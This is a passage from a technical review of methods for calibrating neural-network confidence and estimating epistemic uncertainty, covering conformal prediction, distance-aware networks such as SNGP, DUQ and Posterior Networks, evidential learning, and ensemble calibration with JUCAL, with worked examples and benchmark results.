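Cabezas and colleagues tested EPICSCORE on 13 datasets with numerical targets, using a loss that penalises both wide intervals and missed values. The neural network version was among the best methods on 12 of them. But most of the gain over fixed-width intervals doesn't require a model of epistemic uncertainty. On superconductor data, the loss was 68.2 with a fixed width, 55.0 with widths that varied with the estimated error size, and 53.4 with EPICSCORE. For house prices, the corresponding losses were 7.6, 5.9 and 5.5.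 In a test that used an ImageNet-trained classifier to label CIFAR-100 photographs, EPICSCORE gave larger sets of possible labels for the unusual ones.

### Which guarantee survives

In general, these methods guarantee only marginal coverage, and the simple form of local weighting doesn't guarantee even that. Hore and Barber report Guan's proof that the average coverage of the simple form can be arbitrarily high or low. Guan's full method restores the guarantee by adjusting the quantile level for each input and candidate label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this method is a special case of ordinary conformal prediction with a modified score, so the earlier argument about ranks applies. EPICSCORE also guarantees marginal coverage, however poor its Bayesian model is, if the examples are independent and identically distributed.

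A doctor would like to know whether the set for a particular patient has a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. If exact inputs never repeat, no method can guarantee this for every data distribution without giving trivial answers, such as a set of all possible labels. As with tests of calibration for single inputs, the outcomes of similar patients provide no information about this one without further assumptions.

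Some methods compromise between the two. Hore and Barber prove approximate coverage for all sufficiently regular regions, such as five-year age ranges instead of an exact age. Their method centres the weights on a random point near the input, so two runs can give the same patient different sets. Cabezas and colleagues prove that EPICSCORE's coverage approaches 90% for each input as the calibration set grows, assuming the Bayesian model converges to the true distribution of the scores everywhere. With a finite calibration set, the model is most likely to be wrong in sparse regions. If it extrapolates too confidently there, the sets will be too small, even though the average coverage can still be 90%.

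## Training networks whose confidence falls with distance

Every correction so far leaves the trained network's features unchanged. If the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same feature vector as a familiar one, the nearest-neighbour distance is zero, the density is high and the neighbours' labels agree with the prediction. No correction that uses these features can distinguish the two inputs. Some methods therefore change the training so that unfamiliar inputs stay far from familiar ones in feature space and the output layer's confidence falls with that distance.

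### Feature collapse

This loss of information is known as feature collapse. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe a task with two input values, x_1 and x_2, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Apart from a little noise, the label depends only on the sign of x_1, so the most accurate classifier ignores x_2. A network trained on this task may keep x_1 as its only feature. The input (1, 1000) then has the same feature as (1, 0), although no training example has an x_2 near 1000.

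Whether this is a fault depends on what x_2 means. The network should flag a value of 1,000 if x_2 is a medical measurement, but should ignore it if x_2 is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels can't show which case applies, because x_2 never helped to predict them. Forcing a network to stay sensitive to every input feature can therefore make accurate classification harder.

### Limits on stretching and shrinking

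Let h(x) be the feature vector of an input x. Feature collapse can't happen if the network respects a two-sided bound, called a bi-Lipschitz condition:

L_1 × distance(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L_2 × distance(x, x′)

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the upper limit stops a small change, such as pixel noise, from moving an input far.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). Suppose that g(x) and g(x′) never differ by more than α times the distance between x and x′, with α below 1. Adding g can then cancel at most a share α of the difference between the inputs, so the outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as the inputs. Over B such blocks, the limits become (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B.

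Spectral normalisation is a way to keep α small. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its spectral norm is the largest stretch. At each training step, the procedure estimates this norm and shrinks the whole matrix if the norm exceeds a chosen limit c. With c = 0.9, a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.2 ends up with stretches of 0.9 and 0.06. The procedure doesn't raise the smallest stretch, so the lower limit comes from the residual connections, and without them spectral normalisation does nothing to prevent collapse.

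Even with residual connections, the guarantee is weak. With α = 0.9 and 12 blocks, distances could still shrink by a factor of a trillion. With α = 0.1, they would keep at least 28% of their size, but each block could hardly change its input. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, concede that strictly preserving distance is impossible and probably undesirable. A network has far fewer features than a photograph has pixel values, so some differences have to disappear.

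They therefore choose c by its results on validation data. A benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, used c = 6. A limit above 1 no longer implies any lower bound, unless other parts of the network happen to shrink the corrections. Spectral norms are also defined using ordinary distances between lists of numbers, so for photographs the theorem is about pixel distance, a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing.

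### A variance that returns to its starting value

Preserving distances isn't enough if the output layer ignores them. An ordinary last layer bases its confidence on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, so an input can be far from all the training data and still get a high confidence. A Gaussian process behaves differently. It is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values, and it gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance at x is

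var(x) = k(x, x) − k_*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ k_*

Here k is a kernel such as exp(−distance²/2), k_* lists the kernel values between x and every training example, K contains the values for all pairs of training examples, I is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the noise. The first term is the variance before seeing any data. The second is the reduction due to the training examples, which approaches zero as x moves away from them.

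Take a single training example at 0, with a target score of 3 for "cat" and τ = 0.1. At distance d, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−d²)/1.1, and the mean score is 3·exp(−d²/2)/1.1. The last column applies the S-shaped logistic function to the score, after a correction for the variance that the next part explains:

| Distance | Variance | Mean score | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 2.73 | 0.94 |
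| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.41 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

By a distance of 3, the variance is back at its starting value of 1 and the confidence is close to 50%. Confidence drops mostly because the mean score returns to zero. At a distance of 1, for example, the mean alone would give a confidence of 84%, and the variance lowers it only to 81%.

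Adding data reduces the variance mainly near the new points, as it should for a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Increasing the number of examples at 0 from one to ten lowers the variance there from 0.09 to 0.01, but at a distance of 2 the variance only falls from 0.983 to 0.982.

### SNGP step by step

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combines the two ideas. An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with one row and one column per training example, or 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images, so SNGP approximates it:

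1. Train a residual network as usual, but apply spectral normalisation at every step.
2. Replace the last layer. Multiply the feature vector h by a fixed random matrix W, subtract the result from a fixed random vector b, and take cosines: φ = √(2/D)·cos(b − W·h), with D = 1,024. The product of two such vectors φ approximates the kernel value between the two inputs.
3. Compute each logit as a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in φ, and learn the weights together with the rest of the network.
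4. In the last pass over the training data, add up the matrix Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)·φ_i·φ_iᵀ, where p_i is the predicted probability for training example i and τ now sets the strength of the prior. Then invert it to obtain Σ.
5. For a new input, compute the variance v = φᵀΣφ and the probabilities softmax(logits / √(1 + 0.39·v)).

The square root in the last step acts as a temperature for each input. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.84 at a variance of 0, 0.79 at a variance of 1 and 0.60 at a variance of 10. (The 2020 experiments instead drew ten random sets of logits and averaged their probabilities. Liu and colleagues later found that both approaches perform similarly.)

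Because of the factor p(1 − p) in step 4, a training example with a predicted probability of 0.99 adds only about a twenty-fifth as much to the matrix as one at 0.5. A region full of examples that the network classifies with near certainty can therefore keep a higher variance than expected from the number of examples.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so SNGP's logits can't grow without limit and produce the extreme confidence seen in ReLU networks. But cosines also repeat, and in a one-dimensional test the approximation followed the exact Gaussian process with some added ripples. As a result, the logits far from the data come close to zero but don't quite settle there.

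### How much each part of SNGP contributes

In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ten times with each method. They also tested SNGP with one of its two parts missing. ECE in percent, with ordinary test images before the slash and corrupted ones after it:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.3 / 15.3 | 8.5 / 23.9 | 3.9 |
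| Spectral normalisation only | 2.5 / 17.8 | 9.8 / 27.2 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 2.9 / 17.5 | 6.4 / 16.6 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 1.8 / 9.0 | 2.5 / 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Average of ten ordinary networks | 1.0 / 8.7 | 2.1 / 13.8 | 38.1 |

Spectral normalisation alone made calibration worse, and the Gaussian-process layer alone helped only on CIFAR-100. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, which supports the claim that the output layer needs features with meaningful distances. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

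In a language test, a chatbot had to recognise which of 150 services a sentence asked for. The calibration measurement also included sentences that asked for none of these services. SNGP lowered ECE from 2.4% to 1.4%, but using the Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalisation raised it to 7.5%.

The comparison did not include temperature scaling, so the results don't show how much of the gain on familiar images could have come from fitting a single number. This omission matters even more for the 2022 version, which fits the overall size of the variance by minimising the NLL on held-out data. Liu and colleagues point out that this works much like fitting a temperature.

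### Distances to class centres

DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, has no softmax. It keeps a centre e_c for each class, a running average of the transformed features of that class's examples, and computes

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c·f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c a learned matrix, n the number of coordinates of a centre and σ a chosen length scale. The model predicts the class with the highest K_c, and that value measures its certainty. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.002 per coordinate gives a K_c of 0.90, and one of 0.05 gives 0.08. The values don't have to add up to one, so an input far from every centre can get a low value for all classes.

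To prevent feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (‖gradient of Σ K_c with respect to x‖² − 1)²

The penalty discourages the summed output from changing too fast or too slowly as the input changes. But at any input, it works only in the direction in which the sum changes fastest, so the network can still be insensitive to changes at right angles to that direction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the penalty speculative, although leaving it out clearly worsened results in a two-dimensional test.

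DUQ is also hard to train. Kotelevskii and colleagues couldn't train a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and blamed the penalty. They got DUQ to work by switching to spectral normalisation and tuning carefully, but its score in one detection test still varied by ±6.3 points, compared with ±1.6 for their own method, NUQ. In the 2020 comparison, DUQ's ECE was 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 11.9% on CIFAR-100, both higher than the ordinary network's. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network whose construction guarantees both limits.

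### Densities as evidence

DDU keeps the softmax and adds a density. After training with spectral normalisation, it fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features z and computes

log p(z) = log Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the weight of class c and μ_c and Σ_c are its mean and covariance. A low density signals epistemic uncertainty, and a flat softmax output signals aleatoric uncertainty. This is a clean way to tell a blurred photograph from a thermal image. But DDU leaves the two numbers separate, so the stated confidence is the same as before, however low the density is. Anyone who wants a single calibrated probability still has to combine them, for example with ProCal.

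Density-Softmax does combine them. According to Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, this 2023 method by Bui and Liu joins a density function to the softmax layer, which leads to uniform probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest way to get this behaviour is to multiply the logits by a density score s(x) between 0 and 1:

probabilities = softmax(s(x) · logits)

A score of 0.5 has the same effect as a temperature of 2, and a score of 0 gives every class the same probability. The score s is difficult to scale because density falls steeply with distance in a space with hundreds of features. If s were the density divided by its maximum, nearly all ordinary inputs would get almost uniform probabilities.

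Posterior Networks turn the density into a number of examples. For each class c, they compute

α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c)

and give the class a probability of α_c / Σα. Here N_c is the number of training examples in the class, and p(z | c) comes from a normalising flow that learns together with the rest of the network. Suppose cats and dogs have 1,000 training examples each, and the densities at z are 0.05 and 0.002. The α values are 51 and 3, and the probability of "cat" is 0.94. Far from all the data, both α values are 1 and the probability is 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as the Beta estimate from counts of neighbours, with 50 cats and 2 dogs.

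But a density depends on the scale of the features, so it isn't a count. If all distances in a six-dimensional feature space double, every density falls by a factor of 64. The count of 50 cats falls to 0.8, and the probability drops to 0.63, although the data are the same. Training settles on some scale because the scale affects the loss, but nothing makes the resulting density match the number of real examples near the input.

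### What to fall back on

SNGP, Density-Softmax and Posterior Networks all move towards equal probabilities for all classes. Liu and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. If a classifier knows nothing about an input, the true class could be any of them. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 risks a Brier score of 1.62, while a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.5 whichever class is true. They prove that the best worst-case prediction is

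P(familiar) × model's prediction + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K,

where K is the number of classes. If the model gives "cat" 0.95 and the input has a 60% chance of being familiar, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. When P(unfamiliar) rises with distance, the second term works as a distance-aware prior: a default prediction that gains weight as an input gets further from the data. The worst case can be too pessimistic. A network that knows trucks but not pickup trucks has good reason to favour "truck" for a pickup.

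*Deep Discriminative to Kernel Density Graph for In- and Out-of-distribution Calibrated Inference* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022; published in TMLR in 2025) uses a different default. Far from the training data, its Kernel Density Forest and Kernel Density Network base their predictions on how common each class was in training.

Both methods start from a trained model that divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries, called polytopes. In a ReLU network, all inputs in one polytope switch the same units on and off. In a random forest, they reach the same leaf of every tree. The outermost polytopes extend to infinity, so the original model can be very confident far from the data. Dey and colleagues discard the polytopes without training examples and give each remaining polytope a Gaussian with the mean and spread of its examples.

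For a new input, the method finds the nearest remaining polytope, preferably by what Dey and colleagues call geodesic distance. In a forest, the geodesic distance between two inputs is the share of trees that put them in different leaves. If they share a leaf in 80 of 100 trees, their distance is 0.2. In a network, the distance is the share of paths from input to output with at least one unit that is on for one input and off for the other. If 90% of the units match in each of three layers, 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the paths match, and the distance is about 0.27.

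The density of class y at x is then

f_y(x) = (class y's weight in the polytope) × (Gaussian bump at x) + b / log n,

where n is the number of training examples and b is a small constant. Bayes' rule combines these densities with the class frequencies. Suppose 60% of the training examples are cats and the added constant is 0.001. Where the first terms are 0.3 for cats and 0.05 for dogs, the probability of "cat" is 0.90. Far away, both first terms vanish, the constants cancel and the probability is 0.60. Dey and colleagues prove that the output always approaches the class frequencies as the distance grows, as long as the widths of the bumps are bounded and not zero.

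In simulations on artificial data, each repeated 45 times, both methods improved on the calibration of the original forest or network, inside and outside the training distribution. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. The paper also reports good calibration on tables and photographs, with accuracy mostly preserved or improved.

The results outside the training distribution on these real datasets need a caveat because Dey and colleagues measure error there as the gap between the confidence and the frequency of the most common class. Their methods are designed to approach that frequency, and a program that ignored its input and always reported the class frequencies would have zero error. That frequency may also be the wrong target for confidence. If 90% of the training scans are benign, a blank image would be labelled benign with a confidence of 0.9.

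### Prototypes with learned or fitted confidence

Xing, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-Based Learning from Errors for Confidence Calibration*, train a network to place each example near the centre, or prototype, of its class. The probability of a class is

P(y | x) = exp(−distance to centre of y) / Σ exp(−distance to each centre)

This formula alone doesn't make confidence fall with distance. Distances of 1 and 3 to two centres give a confidence of 0.88, and so do distances of 101 and 103. Xing and colleagues found that accuracy falls steadily as the distance to the centre of the *true* class grows. This is partly true by construction, since the network always predicts the class with the nearest centre. That distance also can't be measured for a new input, because its true class is unknown.

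Xing and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate this distance by outputting a spread σ for each input. They draw random points with this spread around the input's feature vector and average the points' class probabilities, so a larger σ gives a flatter distribution. During training, the points have to land near the centre of the correct class, which requires a large σ when the feature vector lies far from it. The second network is trained only on misclassified training examples, because the many correct ones would push it towards a small σ almost everywhere. They report better calibration than other single-model methods and results comparable to ensembles. But because the second network is trained only on errors on familiar data, it is not guaranteed to output a large σ for inputs unlike that data.

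VOLTA, from April 2026, is much simpler. It trains a deep network with normalised features and learned prototypes on the usual classification loss, then applies temperature scaling. Ray and Srivastava report an ECE of 1.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.4% to 10.2% for ten other methods. They conclude that the extra loss terms in more complicated methods add little.

I would not read much into the size of that gap. One of the ten methods was temperature scaling, which has reached about 1% on harder data in other studies, so the baselines look weak. VOLTA's accuracy of 86% is also well below the 96% that Liu and colleagues' networks had reached on CIFAR-10 six years earlier.

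### A comparison from November 2026

Hofman and colleagues tested most of these methods with the same code. They used AUROC to measure how well each method detects unfamiliar images, separately for images similar to the training classes ("near") and very different ones ("far"). The last column shows how well each method's uncertainty separates its errors from its correct predictions on ImageNet. It is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the network rejects more and more of the most uncertain ones.

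| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet, near / far | ImageNet, error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 / 0.912 | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 / 0.919 | 0.788 / 0.803 | 0.914 |
| SNGP | 0.847 / 0.884 | 0.752 / 0.767 | 0.892 |
| DUQ | 0.857 / 0.902 | not tested | not tested |
| DDU | 0.899 / 0.935 | 0.681 / 0.798 | 0.928 |
| Posterior Networks | 0.837 / 0.887 | 0.547 / 0.564 | 0.879 |
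| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 / 0.890 | 0.735 / 0.743 | 0.907 |

SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in every column. DDU was the best of these methods on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet images that resemble the training classes. The SNGP result fits poorly with the 2020 paper, where SNGP detected unfamiliar images better than the ordinary network, and with the July 2026 survey in which Gillis and Trappenberg call SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods.

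Several differences could explain the conflict. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, so their features had largely formed before spectral normalisation began. The CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, so pretraining can't explain their results, but the loose limit of c = 6 might. The 2020 paper also derived its uncertainty score directly from the logits, while Hofman and colleagues measured disagreement among 100 random sets of logits. With another measure of the same disagreement, SNGP's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.847 to 0.563. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite a 2022 warning that single-model estimates of epistemic uncertainty depend heavily on architecture and training choices.

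None of the columns measures calibration, so they don't contradict the 2020 results for ECE on corrupted images. But SNGP's advantage seems to depend on details that a user would have to get right.

### Does evidential training measure missing knowledge?

Evidential deep learning has the same output as Posterior Networks, a value α_c for each class, but takes it directly from the logits: α_c = 1 + exp(z_c). The sum S of these values is supposed to measure the total evidence, and K/S the epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues found evidential deep learning and Posterior Networks among the worst methods. They see this as support for earlier critiques, including *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman. (Hüllermeier is also an author of the benchmark.)

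The training loss shows where the problem lies. With m_c = α_c/S as the predicted probability and y_c as 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, the usual loss for one example is

Σ (y_c − m_c)² + Σ m_c(1 − m_c) / (S + 1)

The second term shrinks as S grows, whatever the labels are. Suppose 70% of the examples at some location are cats and the network predicts 0.7. The average loss is 0.458 with S = 10, 0.424 with S = 100 and 0.420 with unlimited evidence. So the loss always favours more evidence, however many training examples there are at that location.

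A penalty on large S stops this growth, but it applies once per example, like the loss. With a thousand times as many examples, both are multiplied by a thousand, so the best S stays the same. If the network can choose S freely at each location, S depends on the strength of the penalty, not the amount of data. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to the penalty among the known weaknesses, along with overconfidence far from the data.

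One reply is to get the evidence from somewhere other than the loss. Posterior Networks address the objection about counts by including the count N_c in their formula, and the density in that formula decreases with distance from the training data. Prior networks, an earlier, related method, are trained to give flat outputs on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg accept both as remedies for overconfidence far from the data, but note that prior networks depend on how well the chosen examples represent the inputs the model will receive.

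In the benchmark, though, Posterior Networks, which use the density remedy, scored close to chance on ImageNet. This may be more because flows are hard to train than because the idea is wrong. A successor, the Natural Posterior Network, had AUROCs of 0.26 and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, so far below chance that something probably went wrong in training or scoring.

Another possible defence is that a score can be useful even if it doesn't strictly measure missing knowledge. Active learning tests this, because the network's scores determine which examples people label next. Epistemic uncertainty should be a good guide, since more examples can reduce it. Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. An ordinary network that received random images had an average accuracy of 79.4%. When the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty were added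 instead, Posterior Networks averaged 79.5% and evidential deep learning averaged 62.2%. Part of that deficit may arise because evidential networks learn less well from small datasets, but neither result suggests that the uncertainty scores were a good way to identify images worth labelling.

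## Ensembles and the calibration of their disagreement

An ensemble combines several models for the same task, usually by averaging their class probabilities. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, averaging ten ordinary networks lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs about as much as SNGP did, without a special output layer or any measure of distance. The members tend to disagree more where training data are sparse, so averaging lowers confidence there, though not necessarily by the right amount.

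### Why members disagree where data are sparse

Each member of an ensemble learns to fit the training examples. Near many examples, an unusual output would raise the loss, so the members end up with similar outputs. Elsewhere the loss barely constrains the output, which depends on chance factors such as the starting weights.

The effect is easy to calculate for logistic regression with one feature. Suppose member m has the logit a_m + b_m·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the centre of the training data. If a and b vary independently across members, then

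variance of the logit = var(a) + (x − x̄)² · var(b)

If a and b each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the logits have a standard deviation of 0.1 at the centre, 0.22 at a distance of 2 and 2.0 at a distance of 20. The members disagree more at greater distances, although none of them stores the training examples or looks up neighbours.

The members of an ensemble need some source of variation. Training a logistic regression ten times from different starting weights normally gives the same classifier each time, because the loss has a single minimum. Neural networks have many good solutions, so different starting weights are enough to produce different members.

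Disagreement can also be low far from the training data, and sometimes it should be. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, describes an electronic component with training data between 10°C and 120°C, where every component above 100°C failed. A component at 500°C is far from the training data, but it will almost certainly fail too. A correction based on distance would lower the confidence in "failure". Models that continue the trend would agree on "failure", but they would agree just as strongly if the trend actually stopped at 130°C.

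### Where the members come from

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. Each member is a network trained on the whole dataset, with its own random starting weights and its own order of examples.

Bootstrapping also varies the data. Each member trains on n examples drawn with replacement from the n available, so any given example is missing from about 37% of the samples. About 37% of the members therefore have no training data from a region that contains only one example, while every member trains on roughly 630 of the examples in a region that contains a thousand.

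A random forest trains each decision tree on a bootstrap sample of the data and usually lets each split choose from a random subset of the features. The trees' disagreement stops growing outside the range of the training data, because a tree's output is constant beyond its outermost split. If a feature runs from 0 to 10 in training, an input stays in the same leaf of every tree when that feature changes from 10 to 1,000, so the trees disagree equally about both values.

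Monte Carlo dropout builds an ensemble from one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the Monte Carlo version also does so at prediction time. Running an input through the network 50 times gives 50 slightly different predictions, which serve as the ensemble's members. This takes 49 fewer training runs than an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks but just as many passes per input, and all the members share one set of weights.

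How much the members of an ensemble disagree depends on many training choices. Heiss and colleagues list batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout rate, initialisation, and whether members train on bootstrap samples or the full dataset. Practitioners usually set these without looking at disagreement. Too much regularisation, for instance, tends to make the members too similar and each of them too unsure where data is plentiful.

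### Splitting uncertainty with entropy

The entropy of a list of class probabilities measures how spread out they are:

H(p) = −Σ p_k · log p_k

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally. For an ensemble, the usual split is

total uncertainty = H(average of the members' probabilities)

aleatoric part = average of the members' own entropies

epistemic part = total − aleatoric

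Suppose two ensemble members each give a blurred photograph a 0.5 probability of "cat". The total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. For a thermal image, one member gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives 0.01. The average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.69, but the aleatoric part is 0.06 and the epistemic part 0.64. The ensemble is equally confident about both images, and only the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty shows that more training data might help with the thermal image.

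Some evidence suggests that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty works as intended. Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles trained on 10% and 100% of the data for six text tasks. With 50 members, the epistemic part fell on all six tasks as training data increased, while the aleatoric part showed no systematic decrease.

The numbers are less reliable. With M members, the epistemic part can't exceed log M, which is 1.6 for five members, although the total can reach 6.9 with a thousand classes. Small ensembles also underestimate the epistemic part on average, because the entropy of an average over few members tends to be too low. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) adds that dropout and deep ensembles only approximate the distribution over models that the underlying Bayesian theory requires.

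Wimmer and colleagues also object that the epistemic part can be smaller when the ensemble seems to reflect more ignorance. With two classes, it is 0.69 if half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1, but only 0.19 if their probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though the even spread also leaves open how noisy the labels are. Heiss and colleagues suggest treating epistemic uncertainty as high in both cases. Far from the data, ReLU networks tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1 anyway, so members at the extremes aren't evidence that the labels there are free of noise.

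### Temperature before or after averaging

With two classes, only the difference z between the two logits matters, and 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts it to a probability. In an ensemble of two, the members' values of z might be 2.0 and 2.2 for an input in a dense region, and 0.6 and 3.6 for an input in a sparse region. The average z is 2.1 for both inputs, but the average probabilities are 0.891 and 0.810, so averaging the probabilities already lowers the confidence in the sparse region somewhat.

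Temperature scaling can come after the averaging (pool-then-calibrate) or before it (calibrate-then-pool). A temperature of 2 lowers the dense input's confidence to 0.74 in either order. The sparse input's confidence is 0.67 if the scaling comes after averaging and 0.72 if it comes before, because dividing the logits first also halves the distance between the members' logits.

Calibrating each member separately and then averaging their predictions tends to leave an ensemble underconfident. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. So if every member is calibrated, the ensemble's accuracy is usually higher than its confidence. For example, if three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the third gives "dog" 0.7, the members' average confidence is 0.83 but the ensemble's is only 0.70.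 In 2021, Rahaman and colleagues recommended scaling after averaging, and Heiss and colleagues treat that as the standard method.

A single temperature applied after averaging can't correct dense and sparse regions separately. If the right confidence for the sparse input is 0.54, reaching it takes a temperature of 8.8, which also lowers confidence on the dense input to 0.56.

### Two constants instead of one

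JUCAL, which Heiss and colleagues published in February 2026, adds a second constant that acts only on disagreement. It first divides every member's logits f_m by a temperature c_1. It then multiplies each member's deviation from the average logits f̄ by c_2, applies the softmax to each member and averages the results:

probabilities = average over m of softmax( [f̄ + c_2 · (f_m − f̄)] / c_1 )

Setting c_2 = 1 gives calibrate-then-pool, which reduces to the plain average if c_1 is also 1. With c_2 = 0, all members share the average logits, so the disagreement disappears. One fits both constants by minimising the NLL on the calibration set, for example with a grid search.

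Here is what c_2 does to the two inputs when c_1 = 1:

| Region | Logits, c_2 = 1 | Confidence | Logits, c_2 = 3 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.0 and 2.2 | 0.891 | 1.8 and 2.4 | 0.887 |
| Sparse | 0.6 and 3.6 | 0.810 | −2.4 and 6.6 | 0.541 |

Tripling a small deviation has almost no effect, but tripling a large one moves the ensemble members to opposite sides of the boundary. If the ensemble is underconfident in dense regions and overconfident in sparse ones, the fit can set c_1 below 1 and c_2 above 1.

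JUCAL can stop confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, a problem that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. Suppose that far from the data one member's logit for "cat" is x and the other's is 2x. At x = 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88. At x = 10 both are almost 1, so the members' probabilities agree more closely even though their logits have moved apart. With c_2 = 4, the logits become −0.5x and 3.5x, and the confidence at x = 10 is 0.50. No finite temperature can keep the confidence near 0.50 as x grows, but JUCAL needs a c_2 above 3 to do so in this example. With c_2 = 2, the logits are 0.5x and 2.5x, and the confidence still approaches 1. Because JUCAL fits c_2 to calibration data from familiar regions, the fitted value may well be too low.

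A large c_2 can also overturn a unanimous prediction. Four members with logits of 1, 1, 1 and 5 all predict "cat", and their average probability is 0.80. With c_2 = 3, the logits become −1, −1, −1 and 11, and the average probability of "cat" falls to 0.45. This happens because the one extreme logit raises the mean to 2, so tripling each member's deviation from the mean pushes the other three logits below zero.

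### JUCAL on text and images

Heiss and colleagues used language models that Arango and colleagues had fine-tuned for six text tasks. The models had 17 million to 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A greedy procedure built each ensemble by repeatedly adding the model that most improved the validation NLL, until the ensemble had 5 or 50 members. The table gives the test NLL multiplied by 100. The number before each slash is for models trained on all the data, and the number after it is for models trained on 10% of the data. "Temperature" means temperature scaling after averaging.

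| Task | 5 members, temperature | 5 members, JUCAL | 50 members, temperature | 50 members, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 3.5 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 3.1 |
| News topics | 16.2 / 20.5 | 14.8 / 19.7 | 15.1 / 19.6 | 14.2 / 19.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 12.1 / 14.7 | 11.4 / 14.0 | 11.3 / 13.2 | 10.9 / 13.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SetFit) | 54.3 / 40.5 | 49.7 / 36.8 | 53.1 / 35.9 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
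| Tweets | 50.1 / 52.9 | 47.7 / 52.1 | 47.6 / 49.8 | 46.8 / 49.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 10.2 / 13.1 | 10.1 / 13.0 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 9.8 / 12.6 |

For ensembles of the same size, JUCAL beat the single temperature in almost every case. With 50 members and all the training data, it lowered the NLL by 2% (tweets) to 13% (DBpedia). With 10% of the data the gains were smaller, and there was none on tweets and IMDB. The smaller gains are a little surprising, since less training data should mean more epistemic uncertainty to correct.

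The paper's most striking claim is that 5 members with JUCAL can beat 50 with temperature scaling, using a tenth of the computation per prediction. Measured by NLL, the smaller ensemble did better on four of the six tasks with all the training data, but on only one of the six with 10% of it. For two of those four tasks, DBpedia and SetFit, the collection had only 25 candidate models each, so the ensembles of 50 contained repeats and at most 25 different models had to run.

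JUCAL also improved the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, which temperature scaling after averaging hardly changes. On the full SetFit task, the average size of label sets that contained the right label 99% of the time fell from 2.65 to 2.23, out of three possible labels. Calibrate-then-pool was usually second best on the other measures but among the worst by ECE, as expected from the argument about underconfidence. JUCAL did at least as well as calibrate-then-pool by ECE in all 24 text experiments.

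For images, Heiss and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and they show the results only in charts. They conclude that, across text and images, other methods almost never did significantly better than JUCAL on any measure.

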